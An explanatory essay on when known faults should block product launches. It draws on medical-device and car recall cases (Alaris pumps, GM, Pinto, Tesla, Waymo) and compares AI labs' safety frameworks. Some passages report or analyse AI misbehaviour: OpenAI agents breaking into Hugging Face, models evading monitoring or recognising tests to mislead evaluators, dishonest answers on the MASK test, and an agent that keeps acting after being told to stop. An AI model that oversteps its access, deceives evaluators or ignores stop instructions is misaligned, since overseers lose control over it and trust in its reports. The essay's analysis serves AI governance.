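A fault can also be acceptable for only some patients. The guidance describes a radiation therapy device that is 80% more effective than other technologies against certain aggressive cancers, but more likely than expected to damage healthy tissue in one identifiable group of patients. The manufacturer keeps selling it with a warning about that group.

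Not knowing a device's risks doesn't help a company under these factors. In another example, the maker of a cosmetic device has a backlog of complaints it hasn't evaluated, so nobody knows how often the device hurts people. The FDA counts that uncertainty against the company and sends it a warning letter. AI developers could use a similar rule to avoid rewarding those who don't look for weaknesses.

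### The pump that hospitals couldn't do without

BD said that its Alaris pumps were used in the care of 70% of patients receiving infusions, according to MedTech Dive. *In the Matter of Becton, Dickinson and Company* (2024), a settlement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how the company handled the pumps' faults. BD neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings.

In November 2016, BD warned hospitals that the pump's low-battery alarm could fail, so an unplugged pump might stop without warning. In June 2017 it warned of an error code that could delay or interrupt infusions. BD had prepared a software update to fix the alarm, but the update needed FDA clearance. The company included the update in an application for new features. It withdrew that application in June 2018 because it lacked data on earlier software changes, and it continued to sell pumps with both faults.

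BD eventually linked the two faults to 24 possible serious injuries and no deaths, over a period in which about 2 million pumps delivered about 2.7 billion infusions. That is about one possible serious injury per 110 million infusions. The true rate may be higher because hospitals don't report every injury, but even if they had reported only one in a hundred, it would be about one in a million.

By October 2019, BD had found hundreds of software flaws and put 37 of them in its category for the greatest potential harm. It told the FDA about most of these for the first time that month, and proposed to keep selling the pump while it repaired the pumps already in hospitals over three and a half years. BD judged the pump safe to use. The FDA team disagreed with BD's method of assessment and rejected the plan on 31 October. It said "We cannot allow that to happen" about the flaws being present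 in newly made pumps, and it wanted faster repairs.

BD stopped shipments, resumed them in December without the FDA's agreement, and stopped again in January 2020 when the agency found out. On 4 February it announced a recall, which the FDA rated Class I, covering five problems. BD gave hospitals instructions for reducing the risks until it could fix the software. The FDA later linked the five problems to a total of 55 injuries and one death, MedTech Dive reported.

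Hospitals kept using the pumps throughout. New customers couldn't buy them, but existing customers could order more if they certified a medical necessity. BD decided on these requests itself, although it stood to gain from the sales. Its definition of necessity was fairly generous and included flu season, a new ward or the replacement of old pumps. When COVID-19 increased demand, BD rationed even the approved orders.

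In April 2021, BD asked the FDA to clear a corrected version, and it began repairing pumps two months later, according to Brusco (2023). The FDA cleared the new version in July 2023, almost three and a half years after the recall. Some older pumps were still awaiting repair or replacement, as Healio's *FDA clears updated Alaris infusion pump; recall remediation remains ‘top priority’* (2023) reported.

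The same faults therefore led to different decisions for existing and new customers. Hospitals with Alaris pumps had trained their staff on them and couldn't quickly replace them, so taking the pumps away might have harmed more patients than the faults did. A hospital that had never used Alaris could choose another pump. The low rate of known injuries was a good reason to leave the pumps in use, but the FDA still didn't let BD sell more to new customers.

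### Recalls and updates of AI devices

Some medical devices contain AI, such as software that looks for tumours in scans. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 such devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Sixty of them, or 6.3%, had been recalled. Those 60 accounted for 182 recall events, 109 of which involved errors in diagnosis or measurement.

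Of the 182 recall events, 43.4% came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate reported for all devices that used the same clearance route. A single device could contribute several events, but first recalls were also concentrated soon after launch. About 3.4% of devices had their first recall in the first year, then about 1.6% a year over the next two years, and 0.9% a year over the two after that.

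Lee and colleagues suspect that the clearance process misses early failures. Nearly all the devices went through the 510(k) route, which requires the maker to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market but doesn't require a prospective trial on people. After adjusting for other characteristics, the researchers found that devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall. Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026) studied 903 AI devices and similarly found that those missing information on clinical studies were more likely to be recalled.

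Neither study shows that more testing would have prevented the recalls, since companies that skip validation may be careless in other ways. The Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the numbers in Lee and colleagues' study. The 6.3% recall rate may also understate how many devices had faults, because the study left out software updates that companies didn't label as recalls, and a fault that nobody notices doesn't lead to a recall.

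A device change that could significantly affect safety needs new clearance, even if it is a repair. This protects patients from bad updates, but it can also leave them with a device that has a known fault, as it did with the Alaris battery alarm. In 2022 Congress partly addressed this problem by allowing the FDA to authorise predetermined change control plans. In such a plan, the manufacturer describes which changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what new risks they could bring. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

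The maker of a tumour detector could use such a plan to retrain its software on images from new scanners, provided each version passes the tests the maker promised. It couldn't use the plan to start diagnosing a different disease. The law also requires a competitor that claims equivalence to the detector to compare its product with the version the FDA reviewed, not a later version changed under the plan, so those changes don't move the baseline.

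### Applying device rules to agents

The first step, stating an intended use, is the hardest to apply to a general AI agent. A pump's maker can work out what might go wrong because it knows who will use the pump and for what. The same AI agent may sort a florist's email, pay a builder's invoices and arrange a hospital's shifts, and a misread date matters far more for the hospital than for the florist. A change control plan is difficult for the same reason, since a new model may alter the agent's behaviour in thousands of uses that nobody listed.

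An agent also has no single benefit to weigh against the harm. A trial can show that an implant prevents four in five blood clots, but an agent might save one user an hour and another no time. A developer could treat an agent more like a device by assessing each use separately and switching off the uses it hadn't assessed. Paying invoices, for example, would have its own tests and permissions. This would make the agent safer but less general, and generality is much of what the developer is selling.

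The engineering lesson of the Therac-25 applies whether or not a product has an intended use. If an agent can make payments, the bank or separate software should enforce its spending limit, so that the limit still holds when the model makes a mistake nobody anticipated.

The FDA's factors for faulty devices also apply fairly well to AI agents. Most agents resemble the pregnancy test more than the pump, because a customer who loses one can use a rival product or do the work by hand. If the fault is false reporting, the user may not be able to detect it either. Both factors favour withdrawal. The case for withdrawal is weaker when every rival has the same fault, because switching to another agent doesn't help.

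A developer that finds a fault after launch could follow the Alaris precedent and stop accepting new customers while existing ones move to something else. A developer that finds the fault before launch has less excuse for going ahead. Hospitals kept their faulty pumps because they already relied on them, but no customer relies on an unreleased agent.

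## When does a known fault in a car require a recall?

In the United States, a new car doesn't need a regulator's approval before sale, unlike an infusion pump, which needs clearance from the FDA. The manufacturer certifies that the car meets federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) may check afterwards. AI developers can also mostly release their models without prior approval.

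Tesla's Cybercab, a robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals, is a recent example. Tesla self-certified the car and began commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an audit the same day. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency is examining the data behind the certification, including how far Tesla relied on its own decision that some standards don't apply to such a car.

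A manufacturer has heavier duties after launch. If it determines that its cars have a safety defect, it must report the defect to NHTSA within five working days, notify the owners and repair the cars at its own expense. Federal law requires the notice to owners to describe the defect clearly and evaluate the risk. Car recalls have no equivalent of the FDA's recall classes, so these duties apply to every safety defect. A company can't avoid them by declining to decide whether a defect exists, because in NHTSA's view they also begin when the company should have determined that there was one.

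### What counts as a defect

The definitions in *Title 49* of the U.S. Code leave a lot open. Motor vehicle safety means performance that protects the public against "unreasonable risk" of accidents, and of death or injury when accidents happen. The definition of a defect is circular, since it includes "any defect in performance, construction, a component, or material". Federal judges clarified the definitions in the 1970s in two cases against General Motors (GM).

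The first case, *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), concerned wheels that broke on pickup trucks, some of which were carrying heavy loads. The government argued that a large number of failures proved a defect, whatever the cause. GM replied that only failures within its stated weight limits should count. The D.C. Circuit rejected both positions and held that a part is defective if it has a significant number of failures in normal operation, which includes any misuse the manufacturer can reasonably foresee. GM's lawyer had conceded that everybody knows owners sometimes overload trucks. Failures don't count if they result from ordinary wear or from gross misuse, such as loading a wheel to four times its limit.

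A significant number of failures can be a tiny share of the parts in use. Owners reported 436 failures among about 810,000 wheels, or roughly 1 in 1,900, and a statistician projected that a fuller search would have found 1,503. The court accepted these figures as evidence of a significant number, but sent the case back for trial so that GM could try to prove gross overloading. In *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1987), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia later explained that any non-trivial number of failures is enough to shift the burden of proof to the manufacturer.

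The 1975 court read "unreasonable" as requiring a commonsense balance between safety and expense, so a manufacturer doesn't have to fit brakes that never wear out.

GM had also written to truck owners in 1969 about the danger of overloading. The court held that these letters were no defence, partly because GM had warned about certain uses without admitting that anything was wrong with the wheels. An AI developer that tells users in its system card to check the agent's work would have a similar problem under this law, because it can foresee that many users won't.

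The second case, the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1977), concerned the pitman arm, a steering part, on 1959 and 1960 Cadillacs. GM had sold six times as many replacements for those cars as for the models of adjacent years. GM's expert predicted less than a 1% chance of even one death over the remaining life of the about 40,000 cars still on the road. The majority still found an unreasonable risk. It was enough that pitman arms had broken while people were driving, and that drivers lost control of the car when this happened.

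Judge Harold Leventhal, who had written the 1975 opinion, dissented in part. He would have let GM try to prove that the failures were harmless, but he didn't think a lack of complaints proved it, since GM had never looked for any. He also distinguished the occasional lemon, a risk that buyers accept, from a systematic fault across a whole class of cars. He wrote that if the question had come up when the Cadillacs were new, the government could have enforced a notice without waiting to see how many people got hurt.

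The government has a harder time proving a defect when it has no broken parts to show. It lost *United States v. General Motors (X-Car Lockup)* in the D.C. Circuit in 1988, after relying on circumstantial evidence that the brakes of another GM model were defective.

### The Ford Pinto

In 1970, Ford began selling the Pinto, a small car with its fuel tank behind the rear axle. Prototypes had leaked fuel in Ford's tests when a barrier hit them from behind at 21 miles per hour. No federal standard then covered fuel leaks in rear-end crashes, so Ford could certify the car anyway. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a California appeals court cited evidence that changes costing $15.30 per car would have made the tank safe at 34 to 38 miles per hour.

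The popular story that Ford calculated it would be cheaper to pay for burn deaths than to repair the Pinto is based on a 1973 memo about a proposed federal rule on fuel leaks in rollovers. The memo was not about the Pinto or rear-end crashes. The two Ford employees who wrote it estimated the rule's effects for all 12.5 million cars and light trucks that the industry sold in the United States in a year. At $11 per vehicle, the rule would cost $137 million. It would prevent 180 deaths, 180 serious burns and 2,100 vehicle fires, which they valued at $49.5 million. Ford sent the memo to NHTSA to argue against the rule, and the value of about $200,000 per death came from NHTSA. The law professor Gary Schwartz corrected the story in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991).

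Ford did trade fire safety against money, although not in the famous memo. The appeals court described a different document, from 1971, in which Ford's planners recommended saving $20.9 million by waiting until 1976 to add protection for fuel tanks.

NHTSA opened an investigation in 1977 and counted 27 deaths in rear-end crashes in which a Pinto or its sister model leaked fuel and caught fire. Ford disputed that the cars were defective but recalled 1.5 million of them in June 1978. Schwartz found that the Pinto's overall death rate was similar to that of other small cars, but its record in rear-end fires was worse. The Pinto might have met the criterion of "overall at least as good", but defect law applies to the particular fault, so a good record in other kinds of crashes didn't excuse the fuel tank.

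### The GM ignition switch

In 2002, GM approved an ignition switch that turned more easily than the company's specification allowed. A bump in the road or a heavy key ring could turn the key out of the "run" position while the car was moving. The engine would then stop, the driver would lose power steering, and the airbags wouldn't inflate in a crash.

GM knew about the stalling by 2004, around the time it launched the Chevrolet Cobalt with this switch. Anton Valukas, a lawyer GM hired to investigate, found in his 2014 report that engineers had classed the fault as a customer convenience issue because drivers could still steer and brake. The engineers didn't realise that the fault also disabled the airbags. In 2005 GM turned down a better part that would have cost about 90 cents more per car. It sent dealers a bulletin suggesting that customers take heavy items off their key rings.

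A GM engineer approved a stronger ignition switch in 2006 but kept the old part number, which made it much harder for investigators to work out why older cars had more airbag failures than newer ones. GM began the recall only in February 2014, and it eventually covered 2.6 million cars. GM's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

NHTSA fined GM $35 million, the maximum at the time, for reporting the defect late. In 2015 GM agreed to pay $900 million to settle criminal charges. Prosecutors said that some GM staff had known since the spring of 2012 that the switch could disable airbags, and that dealers kept selling used cars with the switch under GM's certification.

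Most of the delay resulted from the original severity rating. A developer could make the same mistake with an agent that occasionally skips a confirmation message, by rating the fault as a minor annoyance when the agent could also skip the message before a payment.

### Recalls by software update

In February 2023, Tesla recalled 362,758 cars over faults in Full Self-Driving Beta, a system that steered, braked and turned while the driver supervised. The software could go straight on from a turn-only lane, enter a junction without fully stopping at a stop sign, or respond too slowly to a change in the speed limit. Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis and knew of no injuries, but agreed to fix the software over the air. It stopped giving the system to new users until the fix was ready. The legal duty to report and remedy a defect applies whether or not the car has to visit a garage, though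 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, called the word "recall" for such an update "anachronistic and just flat wrong".

A second recall that December covered just over 2 million cars with Autopilot, Tesla's more basic system. NHTSA had concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. As in the wheels case, this was foreseeable misuse, because Tesla told drivers to pay attention and many didn't. The update added more prominent alerts and stricter checks.

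In April 2024, NHTSA reported that such misuse had apparently played a part in at least 13 fatal crashes before the update. It also opened a query into whether the remedy worked, and soon counted 20 crashes in cars that already had it. Tesla required owners to opt in to part of the remedy and let them switch it off again, so that part depended on the same drivers whose inattention was the problem.

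A single crash led Cruise, GM's robotaxi company, to issue a recall. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, but its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. The car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, and Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars that November.

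Cruise estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A single event with a clear cause justified the recall because every car ran the same software and would probably have reacted the same way. Cruise also omitted the dragging from its reports to NHTSA and paid a $1.5 million penalty for that in 2024.

### Waymo's repeated repairs

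Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). It has still had to recall its software repeatedly. Its recalls since December 2025 include these five:

| Filed | Fault | Remedy at the time of filing |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Driving on past a school bus with its stop arm out | Update already on every car |
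| May 2026 | Slowing but not stopping for a flooded lane | None yet; tighter weather limits and new maps |
| June 2026 | Driving at speed into freeway construction zones | Update began four days later |
| November 2026 | Entering closed freeway lanes | None yet; no freeway driving |
| November 2026 | Not staying stopped for an officer directing traffic | Update already complete |

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes how the construction-zone fault in Waymo's cars recurred before the company decided on a recall. On 11 and 19 April, six cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where people were working, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again. Its Safety Board decided on a recall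 on 8 June, and NHTSA received the company's report four days later. The report met the legal deadline, although Waymo's safety committee had begun reviewing the problem seven weeks before the decision.

Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June with new software that was meant to recognise construction zones better. Between 1 October and 9 November, its cars had 11 more incidents in closed lanes, none of which caused a collision or an injury, according to Rivers. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" and banned it. Waymo then suspended freeway driving nationwide, which affected five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). It filed the recall on 19 November while it was still working on a remedy (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over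 Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026).

The school-bus repair may have failed too. Waymo had updated every affected car by 17 November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 cars because most of the known violations happened after the repair, as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports.

A company can install a remote update on thousands of cars within days, but this only helps if the update works. Waymo twice lifted its freeway restrictions after changes that proved inadequate. It would have been safer to keep the restriction until the new software had passed tests on a wide range of closures, including types that had not yet caused trouble.

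### Harm without a malfunction

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes Waymo cars' passing of school buses to an interaction between two software features. None of the cars had a broken part. The older feature was designed to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and had not caused this behaviour on its own. In August 2025, Waymo released a new method of predicting what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting behind a school bus was in the bus's way, and the car drove on with the stop arm still out.

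ISO 26262, the car industry's older standard for electronic systems, covers malfunctions, such as a sensor that fails. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise while everything works as built. Its subject, the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), is the absence of unreasonable risk from inadequate specifications or performance.

An insufficient specification requires the wrong behaviour or leaves something out. In 2022, Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars because it had deliberately programmed them to roll slowly through some stop signs. Insufficient performance means the system can't always do what its designers intended, as when glare from low sun obscures a camera's view. In either case, the hazard appears only under a triggering condition, such as a stop sign or low sun.

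The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Engineers begin with the known hazardous scenarios, which they can address by improving the software, restricting where the car drives, or giving the driver more help. They then search for unknown ones through simulation and varied road tests. Before release, the company has to show that the remaining risk from both groups meets acceptance criteria it has already set. After release, it monitors the cars for scenarios it missed. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse. Like ISO 14971 for medical devices, it gives no general figure for acceptable risk.

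Waymo's interim remedy for flooded roads is an example of restricting a function. The company had no finished repair, so it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, as NHTSA recorded. These changes kept the cars away from flooded roads.

Most weaknesses of AI agents are of this kind. If a user has two contacts named Maria and an agent emails the wrong one, the agent hasn't malfunctioned, because the model is working as its developer trained it. Under ISO 21448, the ambiguous name would be a triggering condition. The developer could have the agent ask which Maria the user means, or stop it from sending emails without review.

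The method is harder to apply to an agent than to a car. Traffic law specifies what a car should do at a school bus, but no comparable rule sets how far an agent may go when a user asks it to "sort out" an invoice. The developer has to write down the correct behaviour before it can tell whether the agent falls short. An agent's open-ended uses also create more possible triggers, unless the developer limits its tools and tasks, just as Waymo can keep its cars off freeways.

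### What carries over to AI agents

US car law, like the FDA's handling of the Alaris pumps, is stricter about new sales than about products already in use. Once a manufacturer has announced a recall, a dealer may not deliver an affected new car until it has been repaired, though owners can usually keep driving theirs. An agent awaiting launch is like the unsold car. A known weakness would count as a defect by this standard only if its risk were unreasonable. But if a weakness would need an urgent fix in a product already in use, the developer should fix it before launch.

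A carmaker also faces a deadline to act once it knows of a fault, which makes it costly to leave the fault unclassified for years, as GM did. An AI developer could set itself a similar deadline, requiring someone with the authority to block a launch to rule on each serious test result within days. This rule would be meant to prevent harm, and would be separate from liability in court for harm that AI products cause.

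Car makers have to treat a remote repair as a recall and put it on public record. Waymo owned all its cars and had repaired every one before it filed the school-bus recall, so it had no other owners to notify and no cars left to fix. It still had to publish what went wrong, when it found out and what it changed. That record let NHTSA ask a year later whether the repair had worked. If an AI developer replaces a faulty model without disclosing it, outsiders have no record to check the repair against.

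A pattern of failures usually matters more than a single one, and for a widely used agent a pattern appears quickly. At 100 incidents a day, the hypothetical email agent would exceed the number of failures that truck owners reported in the wheels case in only five days. AI models' behavior is partly random, so one strange action may be hard to interpret. The developer can run the same task several hundred times, and if the action recurs, the fault is systematic.

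Some faults require a recall regardless of how many people they have injured. In the pitman arm case, where the fault was a steering arm that could break, the majority held that losing control of a moving car was an unreasonable risk in itself. The nearest equivalent among AI failures is an agent that keeps acting after its user has told it to stop. A developer that can reproduce that behaviour before launch has enough evidence to block the release.

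## What do AI companies' own rules say must block a launch, and who decides?

Whether such evidence blocks a release depends mostly on the developer's own rules. Twelve AI companies published safety frameworks after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). A safety framework describes which dangers the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. One feature listed in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* is a commitment to halt development if a dangerous capability appears before the company has mitigations in place.

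### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities. OpenAI chose them because they could lead to severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The harm must also be something nobody could have caused with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Political persuasion didn't meet these criteria, so OpenAI deals with it through its usage rules.

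Each category has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model with High capability significantly increases an existing danger, for example by giving a beginner meaningful help with a known biological weapon. A model with Critical capability creates a new kind of danger, for example by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended computer systems without human help.

In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI promises not to release a model rated High until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model rated Critical needs such safeguards even during development, and OpenAI has to halt development until it has specified them. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but when it rated Astra Critical on 1 September 2026, it still referred readers to the April 2025 version and described the required safeguards in the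 announcement.

OpenAI bases the decision on two internal documents. A Capabilities Report gives the results of automated tests. For each test, OpenAI sets in advance a score that indicates the model may have crossed a threshold. The score alone doesn't determine whether it has, because reviewers also consider how good the tests were and can ask for deeper studies, such as trials with human experts. If the model has crossed a threshold, a Safeguards Report lists the ways severe harm could happen, the safeguards against each, how well they work, and the risk that remains.

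OpenAI gives no figure for "sufficiently minimize". Its staff must set a target for each safeguard, but the framework doesn't include those targets. For example, OpenAI could require a filter that blocks questions about weapons to withstand expert attackers for 100 hours or 1,000 hours, and either would be consistent with the framework. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch considered the 2025 version clearer than the old one but objected that it specifies no level of assurance and so "isn't much of a commitment".

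### Who decides at OpenAI

The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, reviews both reports. It can recommend a launch, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose changes, but it can't block a launch. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the group's members for one-year terms and makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. That person can also decide without the group, so the group can't stall a decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and reverse a decision.

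So if the group found a model's safeguards insufficient, the chief executive could reject its advice and launch the model, unless the board committee intervened. Employees can ask for a summary of the group's recommendation. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for the launch but not the recommendation, so outsiders might never learn that the group and the chief executive had disagreed. BD also judged its own infusion pumps safe to sell, but the FDA could reject that judgement.

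OpenAI's proposed check on training is stronger than its check on launches. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any of its most advanced reinforcement learning runs continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour.) According to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the documentation, and each should be able to veto the run. The framework gives nobody below the chief executive the same power over a launch.

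OpenAI can also lower its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and the change must not meaningfully increase overall risk. OpenAI must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

Those conditions are stricter than simply copying a rival, and the announcement would at least let outsiders object. But the least careful company can still lower everyone else's standard, because a standard kept slightly above a falling minimum also falls. The Safety Advisory Group also counts rivals' models as part of the baseline risk whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, and this can affect a decision without OpenAI announcing anything.

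### A lower bar and new alignment requirements

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it complies with new laws in California and the European Union. It defines systemic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of severe harm from OpenAI's most advanced models, including the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident. This threshold is far lower than the thousands of casualties in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) said was still the foundation of its approach. The newer document also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model.

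If the residual risk exceeds "acceptable levels", OpenAI won't deploy the model without further mitigations. It also has to record why it considers a risk acceptable, and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would fail. The document doesn't give a number for "acceptable". As a safety margin, OpenAI may treat a model as having crossed a threshold when it can't rule that out. It did this with Astra in August, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

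Loss of control is the category closest to everyday misbehaviour by agents, but OpenAI calls most of the levels in this category exploratory. The levels also mainly describe what a model can do, such as evade monitoring, rather than whether it does it. A model that can't evade monitoring could still ignore its instructions every day.

Since August, OpenAI has required stronger evidence throughout training that a model is aligned, meaning that it behaves as intended and responds to human oversight, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For models at least as capable as Sol, OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools. If the monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects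 them to pause the activity. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, extends these safeguards across a model's life. During research, OpenAI confines models to sandboxes (isolated computing environments). For internal use, it tests their alignment and monitors them closely, and for public release it adds protection against misuse and misalignment at scale. OpenAI said its stricter requirements were slowing releases. *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, describes the evidence OpenAI uses, which comes from fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that try to expose bad behaviour.

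### What Anthropic no longer promises

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, used to have a simpler rule. The 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* let it deploy a model if the model was far enough below the capability thresholds or had the safeguards required above them. Anthropic dropped that rule when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December.

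Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, it recommends that any developer of a model able to automate AI research make a strong argument that nobody, including a state, could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet that standard alone. It argues that total risk depends on every developer, and that if one company paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

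Anthropic's main evidence for going ahead with a launch is now its Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. In the report, Anthropic assesses how much of each kind of catastrophic risk remains after mitigations and explains whether it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. A new model doesn't need its own report, but Anthropic has to publish an analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already assessed.

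The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve the report and any launch plans that follow from it. Approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that helps choose the board, is needed only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk. This extra approval is a useful safeguard because a company that wants to launch has an incentive to argue that its rivals are just as dangerous.

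Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it would delay until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it lost its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it would delay until its own protections were at least as good as theirs.

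The promises don't cover what is probably the most likely situation, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but doesn't commit to it. It also concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

Anthropic's July update also changed who sees the evidence. Previously, all staff with regular clearance got an unredacted Risk Report. Now at least 200 employees do, and the rest get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic must disclose each redaction in the public version.

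### Google DeepMind and xAI

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework resembles OpenAI's. When a model reaches what the company calls a critical capability level, Google DeepMind prepares a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. It releases the model only after an internal governance body finds the argument adequate. In the February 2025 version, Google warned that it might not adopt some of the protocols if other developers didn't adopt similar ones.

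xAI, the developer of Grok, set numerical limits in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025. Its models had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about dangerous biology and chemistry. They also had to give dishonest answers less than half the time on a test called MASK, which puts a model under pressure to contradict what it otherwise treats as true. The second limit is one of the few published launch criteria that address an ordinary fault like false reporting, but a model that lied in 49% of the test cases would pass.

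| Company | What blocks a launch | What lifts the block | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High or Critical capability without sufficient safeguards | Evidence that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" severe harm | Chief executive or a delegate; a board committee can reverse the decision |
| Anthropic | Promised delays in two competitive situations; otherwise a judgement about risks and benefits | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or protections that match competitors' | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and trust if marginal risk is central |
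| Google DeepMind | A critical capability level without an adequate safety case | An adequate safety case | An internal governance body |
| xAI | Test results above fixed limits | Results below the limits | Managers inside the company |

### The disagreement over slowing down

OpenAI and Anthropic reached different conclusions about their own safeguards in August 2026. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it intended to release next, and was still holding back its largest planned run. It said this was because its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and because early tests suggested that Astra might have Critical hacking abilities. OpenAI wanted to secure its research systems and gather more evidence of alignment before continuing.

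Anthropic argued that its safeguards did not require it to slow down. Its *Risk Report* (2026), from the same month, breaks its assessment of misaligned models into eight claims. It argues, for example, that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe, undetected misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely.

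Anthropic supports the last of these with four further claims, about its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately bad training, the training of the current models, and its alignment tests. It rates misalignment as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on each ground. Together, the four could make a strong case if they are independent, but a model that recognised when it was being tested could mislead Anthropic on more than one of them. Anthropic lists this possibility among the report's limitations.

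The two companies agree that pausing alone puts a company at a disadvantage, and OpenAI has since argued that doing so can mean losing ground to competitors. They disagreed about whether their safeguards were good enough to continue. OpenAI's containment had just failed, which is stronger evidence than a general argument about risk. Anthropic had some reason for caution too, given the cybersecurity incidents during its own evaluations that it had disclosed on 30 July. Outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic's safeguards were better or its standard was lower, because neither company has said what level of risk would make it pause.

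Anthropic has since moved closer to the idea of slowing down, at least as a policy for all developers. In October it said that rules against deploying dangerous models might also need to cover the speed of research, and it plans to publish a framework for this by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong.

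### Faults too small for the frameworks

These frameworks address catastrophes, and most known weaknesses of agents are much less serious. The hypothetical email agent loses or leaks data 100 times a day and does $7.3 million of harm a year. If its use grew 140-fold, the harm would exceed $1 billion a year, but the average incident would still cost $200. That harm would not meet OpenAI's figures for systemic risk, because they apply to a single incident. The agent could also lose files without having any High capability.

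OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and it deals with lesser harms elsewhere. Anthropic likewise leaves other harms to its usage policy and other research. The reasoning is sound, since a committee that also had to review minor faults, such as misdirected emails, would have less time for severe risks, such as biological weapons. But then companies need another process for deciding when ordinary faults block a launch, and they publish very little about their product reviews.

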